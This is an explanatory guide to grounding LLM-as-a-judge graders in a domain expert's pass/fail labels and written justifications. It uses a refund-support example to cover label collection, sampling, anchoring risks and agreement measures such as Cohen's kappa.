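# Grounding LLM Judges in Expert Labels: Revising the Prompt Until Judge and Expert Agree

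## What an LLM judge is and why experts are needed to ground it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that a team prompts to grade the outputs of an AI system. Teams use one when quality is a matter of judgment and there is more output than people can read. Code can check that an order number exists or that a date meets a deadline, but it is little help in deciding whether a reply to an angry customer strikes the right tone, or whether a summary of a patient's history leaves out something the doctor needs. A person can decide that, but slowly. An LLM judge can grade every output at low cost, but someone then has to check whether its grades are right.

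Grounding a judge means making its labels match those of a subject-matter expert whose professional judgment the team wants it to reproduce. The expert labels a small sample of outputs and writes a reason for each label. The team compares the judge's labels with the expert's and revises the judge's prompt until the two agree on outputs that were not used to revise it.

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. One employee, the policy expert, knows the refund rules and handles the disputes that follow when the assistant gets them wrong. The assistant writes thousands of answers and the expert can read only a few hundred, so the shop wants an LLM judge to assess the rest.

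### The parts of a judge

Snorkel AI's *LLM-as-a-judge for enterprises* (2025), a guide from a company that sells data-labelling software, describes a judge as having three parts: the item, the prompt template and the model. In the refund case, the item is a customer's question together with the assistant's answer. The template is a fixed text with empty slots. A program fills the slots with each item in turn and sends the result to the model. The model can be any capable LLM, including the one that powers the assistant, because the two jobs use different prompts.

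Most of the work goes into writing the template. Snorkel AI publishes a sample for checking compliance with company policy. It has slots for the question, the response and the relevant policy sections, followed by instructions to decide whether the response complies and to justify the decision by citing the policy. It also defines the two permitted labels. Templates like this usually require output in JSON, a text format that software can parse, so that a program can tally thousands of verdicts.

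The slots in a judge's prompt template matter as much as the wording. If the template has no slot for the delivery date, no judge can tell whether the assistant was right to refuse a late refund. Including the whole customer record is also a mistake, because surplus context can make a judge worse, according to *AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev by the evaluation specialists Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar.

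Some teams separate the part of the prompt they intend to revise from the rest. The judge in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) grades the short texts that explain why a service recommended something, and it returns a label and a reason. Its prompt stays constant except for one slot, which holds the rubric (the written criteria for the grade).

The label usually takes one of three forms:

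- Pass or fail. The answer complies with the refund policy or it doesn't.
- A score, such as 1 to 5 for the clarity of a contract clause.
- A choice between two answers, such as which of two replies fits company policy better. This suits a comparison of two versions of a product, though the better of two replies may still be one that nobody should send.

The refund judge returns pass or fail, because the expert's question about each answer is whether the shop can stand behind it.

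### Generic standards and the expert's standards

A capable model with a sensible prompt template will produce confident, well-argued grades from the start, but they can still be far from the expert's.

Databricks' *MemAlign*, a post introducing a tool for adapting judges to expert feedback, describes a user who asks a data assistant for revenue by customer segment in the last quarter of 2024. The assistant writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. An LLM judge approves the query because its syntax is correct, its joins are proper and it is efficient. The expert rejects it because it reads the raw tables instead of the company's certified view, a vetted version of the data for analysts to use. The query also counts cancelled orders and adds up different currencies without converting them. It would still run and return a plausible figure. A judge could not learn from the query,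 or from general knowledge of SQL, that this company has a certified view.

In another of the post's cases, a frustrated customer reports a double charge. The bot explains that the customer's change of payment method caused it and that one charge will be reversed within five to seven business days. The judge passes the reply because it answers the question, gives the cause and sets out a timeline. The expert fails it for being too cold and says it should open with reassurance and close with an offer of support. A tax office might accept the same reply. Each company sets its own standard, and the judge can't apply it until someone puts it in the prompt.

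(The post's remaining example is less clean. A user asks an assistant to delete all files in the home directory, the judge finds the language appropriate, and the expert sees malicious intent. People do delete their own files, so the right label depends on whose directory it is and where the assistant runs. What the judge lacks there may be context more than a professional standard.)

According to Databricks, LLM judges and experts disagree because the judge grades against generic best practice, while the expert draws on business aims, internal policies and past incidents that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. If that is right, better models will remove only part of the disagreement, because a model can get much better at SQL without having any information about one company's tables.

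The same thing would happen at the shop. Say the assistant politely and clearly tells a customer that the money will be back in their account within five business days. Under the written policy, the shop will *issue* refunds within five business days, but the customer's bank may take another week. A judge can easily pass that answer, even with the policy in its prompt, because the number of days matches. The expert fails it because they have handled complaints from customers who were still waiting for their money on day six.

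Without the expert's standard, a judge may reward an answer's surface features. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes judges that rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, mistook clear organisation for completeness, and treated an assertive tone as professional credibility. Liu, Zaharia and Datta, in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes*, found the same problem when evaluating a coding assistant for the Databricks platform. GPT-4, as judge, passed nearly every answer, including many that the engineers had rejected.

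As a remedy, the engineers wrote a short note for each test question on what a good answer must contain. For example, an answer to a question about dropping all the tables in a schema (a named group of tables) should either list the tables and drop each one, or drop the whole schema and explain the risks. With the notes in the prompt, the same models came much closer to the engineers' labels, so they could apply the standard well enough once they had it. Liu and colleagues caution that some people both wrote notes and labelled answers, which may have inflated the agreement.

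Clarifying a rubric without consulting an expert may not bring LLM judges closer to expert ratings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a version of this approach with five judges from three providers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim identified the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them, without using any human labels. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the criteria Han and Kim had fixed in advance. They tried only one rewriting procedure, on rubrics from public benchmarks, but a shop's private refund rules are unlikely to be an easier case.

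The expert's reasons matter as well as the labels. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's answer that a clinician and an LLM judge both marked incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing safety advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. With only the labels, the team would have recorded this as agreement and had no sign that the judge might disagree with the clinician on the next answer.

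### The loop, with 240 labels

Grounding a judge is a loop of labelling, comparing and revising. In the refund case it goes like this:

1. The policy expert marks 240 of the assistant's answers pass or fail and writes a justification for each label, in enough detail for a new employee to follow.
2. The team divides the answers into a pool of 40 that may appear in the prompt, a development set of 100 and a test set of 100. Each hundred contains 20 failures.
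3. The team runs a first version of the judge on the development set and lists every answer on which judge and expert differ, with the two justifications side by side.
4. The team copies some of the 40 pooled answers into the prompt, along with the expert's labels and justifications. These are few-shot examples: graded items that show the judge how to grade.
5. The team studies the disagreements that remain, rewrites the instructions, and runs the development set again. This step repeats, often with a change of examples, until agreement is good enough for the purpose.
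6. The team runs the finished judge on the test set, which has stayed out of every revision.
7. If the result holds, the judge goes to work on the thousands of answers that the expert will never read.
8. From time to time, and after any material change such as a new model or a new refund rule, the expert labels a fresh sample and the team checks the judge again.

The separate test set is needed because each revision makes the development set weaker evidence of how well the judge works. After ten rounds of edits, each prompted by a mistake on the same hundred answers, the judge will do well on those hundred. It may be applying the refund policy better, or its instructions may just happen to fit those answers, and the only way to find out is to test it on new ones.

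The division follows hamel.dev's recommendation of 10 to 20 percent for prompt examples and 40 to 45 percent each for the development and test sets. The shop has 20 failures in each of those two sets, fewer than the 30 to 50 the guide suggests where possible.

The loop can be quite low-tech. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) describes one that Husain ran with the software company Honeycomb, for a feature that turns plain-English requests into database queries. Husain sent Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, a spreadsheet of requests, queries and the judge's critiques. Carter added his own verdicts and critiques, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt. Three rounds produced enough agreement. Reading the judge's critiques also showed Carter that he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. This is an example of criteria drift, the researchers' term for experts'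 tendency to change their standards as they grade.

### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Each revision in this loop changes the prompt's text and leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, as they were. Fine-tuning changes those weights by continuing the model's training on labelled examples. With grounding by prompt, the model acts as a refund judge only while the refund prompt is in its input, so the next request can use the same model for a different task.

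An expert can read a prompt, object to a sentence and have it removed the same afternoon, but nobody can find the rule about bank delays in a fine-tuned model's weights. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of labelled data, which Databricks says is slow and costly to collect from experts. Databricks also complains of prompts with contradictory instructions and of weeks spent patching edge cases. Its tool, MemAlign, stores expert feedback outside the model and adds it to the prompt, so it also leaves the weights unchanged.

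Husain prefers not to fine-tune judges and would rather spend the effort on the model inside the product, with an exception for small specialised classifiers. Fine-tuning can also come after grounding. Snorkel AI describes training a small model to copy a large judge's verdicts when a live product can't wait for the large one. (The same guide speaks loosely of ways to "fine-tune the prompt". It means editing the prompt.)

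### Where the practice came from

The research starting point is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, April 2024), which argued that LLM graders inherit the faults of the models they grade, so people have to check the graders too. Their tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and generated several candidate checks for each, some in code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. While the candidates ran, the user gave a thumbs up or down to a sample of outputs, and EvalGen then kept the candidate that best matched those grades. Later practice mostly revises one prompt instead of choosing among several, but it uses human grades for the same purpose.

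A commercial product soon adopted the idea. In June that year, *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) cited the EvalGen paper as a motivation for a new feature in LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing AI applications. When a user corrected a judge's verdict, LangSmith stored the correction and added it to later prompts as a few-shot example.

Husain's guide followed in October 2024 and described a routine called "critique shadowing." Practitioners find the one expert whose judgment counts, collect that expert's pass-or-fail labels and written critiques, build the judge from them, and refine the prompt until the judge and the expert agree. Husain, who had by then helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, admits that the judge is partly a pretext for making people look carefully at their own data, which he thinks provides most of the value.

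Vendors then built the comparison into their products. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) announced a screen that shows human grades beside the judge's and recalculates an alignment score for each new version of the prompt. By September 2026, Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* documented a single command that takes a judge and a batch of expert corrections and returns a revised judge. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, a manual page for the data-labelling tool Potato, describes aligning a judge to roughly 100 to 200 human labels as the "standard" workflow.

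## Collecting expert labels and justifications

The expert's labels are the standard for every later step. If the expert labels carelessly or inconsistently, each revision of the prompt brings the judge closer to a bad standard, even though its agreement with the expert may rise.

### Who labels

On hamel.dev, Husain recommends looking for one expert, such as a psychologist for a mental-health assistant or a customer service director for a support bot. Developers often take that role themselves or ask their manager to, which he calls "a recipe for disaster." In a small company the founder may be the expert, but Husain would then check the founder's views against user feedback.

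The main argument for a single expert is consistency. Suppose two employees label refund answers, and one fails every answer that ignores bank delays while the other passes a few. When the judge disagrees with a label, the team can't tell whether to change the prompt or the label. Husain and Shankar, also on hamel.dev, recommend a "benevolent dictator" who listens to colleagues but has the final say. They suspect that a team that needs five experts to judge one interaction has made its product's scope too broad.

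Experts can differ even on a narrow question. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts each made 1,050 annotations of conversations from four datasets. They mostly agreed. The paper treats their remaining differences as reasonable and uses the median of the three ratings, rather than any one expert's rating, as its reference.

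A judge built with one expert also picks up that person's biases, according to Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*. If the policy expert dislikes apologies, the judge may learn to fail apologetic answers, and the test set won't expose the problem because the same person labelled it. Chrome for Developers considers two experts a good compromise on a budget, since they can at least spot disagreements, but prefers three or more so that a majority can settle a pass-or-fail label. MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, a manual page for a toolkit that adapts judges to human feedback, also calls for several reviewers.

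Taking a majority vote among experts seems to remove some noise from their labels. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of LLM agents that work in teams, four experts checked 100 recorded runs for several kinds of failure. They agreed least on whether a long transcript contained invented values, which some people judge more strictly than others. Chance-corrected agreement on this question was only 0.40 among the experts, but 0.71 between an LLM judge and their majority vote.

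A majority vote can also discard the expertise the team wanted. If two refund clerks pass an answer, but the colleague who handles disputes fails it for ignoring the bank's delay, the majority is wrong by the shop's own standard. Adjudication, in which labellers discuss a disputed item and agree on a label, handles this better. In the version on hamel.dev, people label the same items independently, then meet to discuss their disagreements and ask which part of the rubric caused each one. They add a definition, rule or example to the rubric and relabel the affected items. If they still disagree, one domain expert decides and records the reason.

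*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two education experts who did something similar every week for six months. They sorted tutors' remarks in maths sessions into 29 categories, and when they couldn't agree on a remark, they set it aside until they had improved their written rules. But they never revisited a label they had agreed on, even after the rules changed, so some of the 4,032 labels from those months may follow rules they later dropped. A set of 240 refund answers is small enough to relabel when the rules change, which avoids this problem.

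The shop may not be able to spare three experts. Chrome for Developers suggests a check that takes less expert time, in which a second expert reviews a small part of the first one's work. If the two disagree, they fix the rubric before anyone does more labeling.

Replacing the expert with cheaper labellers is not worth the savings. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, found that an LLM labelled more accurately than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. Trainees' labels could therefore be worse than those of the judge they are supposed to correct. Outside experts can be suitable, however. Husain and Shankar approve of AnkiHub's hiring of fourth-year medical students to evaluate its systems for medical content, for example. Some fields require experts with more specialised knowledge. *Thomson* (2026), a report on language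 models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, describes assigning experts by practice area and sub-specialty.

### Which answers to label

Real customer questions are the best source, and a shop with a running assistant has thousands of them. A team with a new product can have an LLM write the questions, then feed them to the product and label its answers. The LLM should write only the customer's side, because the expert needs to see how the product itself behaves.

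Asking an LLM for "test queries" tends to produce bland and repetitive ones. Husain and Shankar recommend listing the ways in which questions vary and combining them. Husain often uses features, scenarios and personas. For refunds, a combination might be a status request (the feature), an order number that doesn't exist (the scenario) and an angry customer (the persona). The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, has an LLM add more, and uses a second prompt to turn each into a message, such as "Third time asking. Where is my money for order 4471??" Order 4471 must be absent from the database, or the assistant will find it and the scenario won't occur.

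Synthetic questions can't show how common a failure is. They also tend to miss the oddities of specialised material such as legal filings, and LLMs write unrealistic samples in languages that were scarce in their training text. A model asked for refund questions probably won't invent a customer who paid half with a gift card and returned one item from a discounted bundle. Husain and Shankar advise comparing synthetic examples with real ones as soon as real ones are available.

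A sample that covers many situations may still contain too few failures. If the assistant gets one refund answer in twenty wrong, a random sample of 100 answers will contain about five failures. The expert would have to read about 800 random answers to collect the 40 failures in the shop's development and test sets. MLflow advises that each label should make up at least 30 percent of the sample. *The Collaboration Tax* goes further, using 50 failures and 50 successes spread across task categories.

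So teams usually enrich the sample, which means looking for likely failures and giving the expert more of them. hamel.dev lists several ways to find them:

- Customer complaints lead to some failures but miss the ones nobody reports.
- Unusually long conversations or repeated attempts may signal trouble, or just a complicated order.
- An existing judge or classifier can flag suspects, though mostly of kinds it already recognises.
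- Grouping similar conversations and sampling from each group gives wider coverage, but the result depends on how the software groups them.

Complaints aren't enough to find bad answers. The customer who was promised money within five business days is happy with that answer on the day, and may complain only a week later, perhaps by phone, if at all. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random items in every batch.

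Another option is to look for items on which several LLMs disagree. He and colleagues had six models from different providers label 6,595 tutors' remarks using an early version of the experts' rules. They scored each remark by how evenly the models' votes split:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. *D* is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each picks a different label. With only pass and fail as labels, a five-to-one split among six models scores 0.25 and an even split scores 0.39. Measuring disagreement is a good way to find unclear rules, but it can't find errors that all the models share. If all six wrongly pass the five-day promise, *D* is 0 and the expert never sees it.

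An enriched sample no longer resembles the assistant's daily work, so the shop can't conclude from 20 failures in a hundred that the assistant fails a fifth of the time. It needs a separate random batch to estimate the true rate. Failures that led to complaints may also be more blatant than the ones nobody noticed, so a judge tested mostly on failures that led to complaints may look better at catching failures than it is. If the team records how it found each answer, it can check this later.

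### How many labels to start with

The recommended number of items to label varies with the purpose. MLflow's tools need at least 10 items with both a human and a judge label to run, and the sample code in its manual uses 15. Chrome for Developers has its experts label 30 to 50 samples. Husain's 2024 guide on hamel.dev recommends starting with around 30 and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear, since the goal is to learn what goes wrong.

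In their newer advice on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar suggest looking for failures in a varied pool of about 100 items, and reading at least the first 30 by hand before an AI agent helps search the rest. To build and check a judge, they recommend 100 to 200 labels *for each kind of failure* it will grade, so the shop's 240 labels are adequate for one pass-or-fail question. If the team later wants separate judges for timing errors and for tone, it can reuse answers that bear on both, but it will probably need more labels.

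Stopping when nothing new turns up is sensible, but it works badly for rare failures. A failure that affects one answer in 50 has a 55 percent chance of not appearing in 30 random answers, and a 13 percent chance of not appearing in 100. Enrichment helps only if the team has some idea what to search for.

The first batch may also show that it's too early to build a judge. If nine of the first 30 answers quote last year's return window, the shop should correct the assistant and collect new answers before the expert labels 210 more. This is why Husain puts fixing obvious errors before building the judge.

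The two education experts took an average of 169 minutes each to label 60 remarks and write their reasons. At that pace, the policy expert would need about eleven hours to label 240 refund answers. Choosing between pass and fail should be quicker than choosing among 30 options (the 29 categories plus "none"), but the policy expert may have to look up orders.

### Pass/fail or a graded scale

Husain and Shankar argue firmly for pass-or-fail labels. On a 1-to-5 scale, people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4, and they tend to choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. A team whose average rises from 3.2 to 3.7 may not know what improved for customers. With only two labels, the expert has to decide whether a fault matters.

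They also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is true if experts use the points inconsistently, so the argument is the same as the one about consistency. A scale that experts use consistently carries more information than the same ratings reduced to pass and fail.

The case for grades is that quality often comes in degrees, and a pass-or-fail label can hide progress. A reply that improves from rude to curt may fail both times. Grades also work better on a narrow question than on overall quality. The judge in *Thomson* checks a research report against one requirement at a time and decides whether the report addressed it, partly addressed it, did not address it or contradicted it. The report gets 1 point for addressing the requirement, half a point for partly addressing it and nothing otherwise. "Partly addressed" is much easier to apply consistently than a 3 for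 overall quality. Husain and Shankar would get a similar result from several pass-or-fail checks, such as counting how many of five expected facts appear.

For matters of taste, a comparison may be easier than either. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a guide on eugeneyan.com, recommends pass/fail labels for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. For subjective criteria, such as which of two summaries is more concise, it recommends win, lose or tie. Ties matter because forcing people to choose between near-identical texts adds noise.

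The policy expert labels refund answers pass or fail, and the justification can record any finer differences.

### Writing a justification that a judge can use

Take the answer that promises the customer their money within five business days. The expert could justify the label like this:

> Fail. Wrong about refund timing.

Or like this:

> This answer fails because it says the money will be "in your account within five business days." We have five business days to issue the refund, and the customer's bank may then take another week. Customers who believe this answer complain when the money hasn't arrived by day six. It would pass if it said when we issue the refund and warned that the bank may take longer. The tone is fine and the customer does qualify for a refund.

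The first justification is true but easy to misread. A judge, or a new employee, might conclude that five is the wrong number and start failing answers that correctly say the shop will *issue* refunds within five business days. The second quotes the offending words, gives the rule behind the objection and describes an answer that would pass. Its last sentence also rules out two other explanations for the label.

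Husain says a new employee should be able to follow the reasoning in a justification, because the justification may end up in the judge's prompt as an example. He says that being too terse is a common mistake. *Thomson* applies a similar test to its rubric items, which another professional in the field should be able to use without experience of the particular niche. Even a long justification can fail Husain's test if it relies on information the judge doesn't have. For example, "This customer always complains" doesn't help a judge that has no access to the customer's history.

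Experts can also easily describe a fault without saying whether it decided the label. Husain's own examples on hamel.dev have this problem. In one, a bot cancels a flight without asking for confirmation. The critique calls this a "critical oversight," but the answer passes because the bot did what the user asked. In another, a bot asks for an account number without a secure identity check, and the answer fails for a "critical oversight." Someone reading both would struggle to tell which oversights are serious enough to fail an answer.

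Passing labels need written reasons too. Chrome for Developers gives the example of an expert approving the motto "Unlock your kinetic potential" because "kinetic" ties the brand to physical energy and the phrase suits competitive runners. If the expert wrote only "pass", the team wouldn't know which of those mattered. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* reports that the researchers struggled to evaluate labels because they didn't know what the annotators had focused on. Even if written reasons improved the judge no more than the labels alone, the team would need them to diagnose disagreements.

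Husain and Shankar ask expert reviewers to describe the problem as the user experiences it and leave the technical cause for later. An expert who finds writing slow can talk through a handful of answers while a colleague takes notes. Husain and Shankar say an hour of this can be very informative.

Sources disagree on whether experts should write a rubric before they start labeling. Chrome for Developers has them agree on strict criteria first so that they label consistently. Husain and Shankar think this makes reviewers overlook problems that aren't on the list. In their example, a support agent passes refund requests to a human, as the policy requires, and only someone who reads the conversations notices how much this frustrates customers. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) report a similar problem in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They interviewed eight practitioners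 as they tried out an evaluation tool, and one struggled because the tool required criteria before showing any outputs. A single expert can start with open notes and write the rubric after about 30 answers. Several experts need shared rules sooner, but they can still read a first batch before agreeing on them.

### Learning criteria from comments experts have already written

Some organisations already have years of expert feedback in the margins of drafts. The shop's policy expert may have spent months commenting on replies written by new staff. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM can turn such comments into a usable rubric.

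Their method first has an LLM read a set of documents with expert comments and draft a rubric. Each criterion covers when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and typical examples. A model then uses the rubric to predict what an expert said about a passage, and lists the criteria it used. Another LLM scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for whether it raises the same concern at the same level of detail. A model then revises the rubric based on the mismatches. The process runs for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.

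On new documents from nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of one and 4.93 with the refined version. It was 3.97 when the model was given the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. So most of the gain came from the first draft, and ten rounds of refinement added 0.27. For reviews of research proposals, refinement expanded the rubric from five items to nine, including one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

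However, the average overstates how well the method works. Only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people, and the gains there were small, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The large gains came from tasks in which an LLM had used a rubric to generate the comments, including one on cybersecurity that went from 1.18 to 7.43. A rubric should be easier to recover from comments that were generated with one. Yoshida and colleagues also told the model which passages to comment on, so the experiment didn't test whether a rubric helps a model notice problems. They used an LLM to score the predictions as well.

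For the shop, old comments seem to be an easy way to draft a rubric. The policy expert would still have to correct the draft and label the 240 answers, since people tend to comment only on what is wrong.

### Letting an LLM label first

Chrome for Developers offers a shortcut called "verify only", in which an LLM writes the first labels and reasons, and experts check and correct them. It says this is faster than judging from scratch, but gives no measurements. The danger is that experts may anchor on the LLM's labels, since people tend to stay close to the first answer they see.

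*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared labelling with and without GPT-4's suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text with a disclosure that they came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

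Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, though this may be because they also had to rate the suggestions. The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. By majority vote, workers who hadn't seen the suggestions chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, while those who had seen them chose 81 to 87 percent. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

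Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

For a team grounding a judge, this matters more than the lost seconds. Suppose an LLM wrongly passes the answer with the five-day promise, and the policy expert, reviewing the 150th answer of the week, accepts the label. The judge's mistake now counts as correct in the test set. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call people's uncritical acceptance of LLM labels the "rubber-stamp effect." A better model would make fewer mistakes, but those the expert accepted would be just as hard to find, because the labels meant to expose them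 would contain the same mistakes.

Crowdworkers aren't experts, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who handles refund disputes for a living may be quicker to overrule a model. A study by He and colleagues provides some evidence from experts. Two education experts first accepted, rejected or edited each change that an LLM had proposed to the labelling rules. Later they labelled disputed remarks and explained their choices without seeing any model's prediction, and an LLM rewrote the rules from those explanations. Six LLMs then applied each set of rules to the 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled.

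| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy of the LLMs' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original rules | – | 53.4% |
| Checked an LLM's proposed changes | 53 minutes | 53.7% at best |
| Labelled remarks blind, with reasons | 169 minutes | 64.9% |

Checking saved each expert nearly two hours but hardly improved the rules. The comparison is imperfect because the experts always did the checking first, and they checked rules for only 12 categories, while their blind labels involved 24. They also checked rules rather than individual labels, and neither study measured how far an expert anchors on an LLM's pass or fail, so it is uncertain how much "verify only" would bias the shop's labels. It might save one person a few hours, which seems too little to justify the risk for the development and test sets.

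LLMs can still help after people have started labeling. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar have people label the first 30 items unaided because early suggestions can bias them. An agent may then search for similar cases and group the notes, but a person checks every label used to test a judge.

### Blind labelling and what the expert sees

Blind labelling means that the expert decides before seeing the judge's verdict. This takes some attention because common tools make it easy to show the verdict first. MLflow's review screen shows any existing judge assessments next to the answer, and according to its manual, people can give feedback before or after the judge runs. In the Honeycomb project, the spreadsheet that Husain sent to Phillip Carter included the judge's verdicts as well as its critiques. Carter and the judge reached more than 90 percent agreement, though some of that agreement may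 be due to anchoring.

The critiques can still help the policy expert spot inconsistencies, as they helped Carter. The shop only has to record the expert's label and justification before revealing the judge's. If the expert then changes their mind, the team should keep both versions, since the first shows what the expert thought before seeing the judge's.

The expert also shouldn't know why an answer is in the sample. If all the answers that led to complaints arrive in one batch, the expert will expect failures. To avoid this, He and colleagues shuffled the remarks and hid the category for which they had picked each one.

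When only one expert is available, Chrome for Developers suggests checking that person's consistency by having them relabel a random 10 percent of the answers a week later, without seeing their earlier labels. For the shop, that means 24 answers. If four of the new labels differ from the old ones, the rubric probably has a gap, and comparing the old and new justifications should show where. Twenty-four answers are too few to measure the expert's consistency precisely, but enough to catch a serious problem.

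The expert needs enough context to make the decision, preferably on one screen. For a refund answer, that means:

- the whole conversation, laid out as the customer saw it
- the order, with its delivery date and payment method
- what the assistant actually did, such as whether it issued the refund it announced
- the refund policy that applied on the day of the answer

A spreadsheet can be enough, but Husain and Shankar prefer a small custom tool with keyboard shortcuts and minor details collapsed. They say teams with such tools often work about ten times faster, though this is an impression from their consulting, not a measurement.

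The expert's screen and the judge's prompt should contain the same relevant facts. If the expert checks the payments system to see whether a refund went out, the team has to add the payment record to the judge's prompt or ask the expert to label only what the conversation shows.

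## Measuring agreement between judge and expert

With the expert's labels in hand, the team runs the first version of the judge on the 100 answers in the development set. The expert failed 20 of these answers and passed 80. The judge fails 8 of the 20 and, wrongly, 4 of the 80. Every statistic for pass-or-fail labels comes from four counts:

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert failed it | 8 (true positives, *TP*) | 12 (false negatives, *FN*) |
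| Expert passed it | 4 (false positives, *FP*) | 76 (true negatives, *TN*) |

"Positive" means a failure here, because finding failures is the judge's job. "True" and "false" take the expert to be right.

### Measures for pass-or-fail labels

Four of the common measures are simple shares:

- Raw agreement is the share of all answers on which judge and expert give the same label: $(TP+TN)/N = 84/100$, or 84 percent.
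- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of the expert's failures that the judge also fails: $TP/(TP+FN) = 8/20$, or 40 percent.
- Specificity is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes: $TN/(TN+FP) = 76/80$, or 95 percent.
- Precision is the share of the judge's failures that the expert also failed: $TP/(TP+FP) = 8/12$, or 67 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance:

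$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if judge and expert each kept their own failure rate but assigned verdicts at random. The expert fails 20 percent of answers and the judge 12 percent. By chance they would both fail 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4 percent and both pass 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.728. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.41, which means that agreement is 41 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

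It helps to compare this judge with one that passes everything, and with a later version whose revised prompt catches 16 of the 20 failures:

| | Passes everything | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Passes wrongly failed | 0 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% | 95% |
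| Precision | undefined | 67% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

An agreement of 84 percent is only slightly better than the 80 percent a judge can get without reading the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers. They complain that validation in practice relies on this kind of agreement, which is not corrected for chance and so overstates how well judges tell good outputs from bad.

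An agreement target can be ambiguous if it doesn't name the statistic. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of LLM-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 with human labels. All four of the study's judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. Another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.76 on items from professionals' reports and 0.47 on items from machine-written ones. The 0.47 is the relevant figure for a team that wants to grade an AI system.

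The same raw agreement can also give different kappas on different tasks, because chance agreement varies. In *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark on new Korean words, the judge that scored models' definitions agreed with a human rater on 81.3 percent of items. This was slightly less than the first refund judge, but its kappa was higher, at 0.72. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 33 percent, compared with 73 percent for the refund labels.

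Kappa has a blind spot of its own, which is the kind of error. Suppose a third refund judge caught all 20 failures but wrongly failed 10 good answers. Its kappa would be 0.74, practically the same as the revised judge's 0.75. A shop that loses money and goodwill on every bad answer would probably prefer this third judge, while one whose staff must read every flagged answer might not. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that accuracy, kappa and F1 all stay the same if the false positives and false negatives trade places, so only precision and recall can separate a judge that misses failures from one that sees too many. (F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, which gives 0.50 for the first prompt and 0.80 for the revised one. It ignores the correct passes entirely.)

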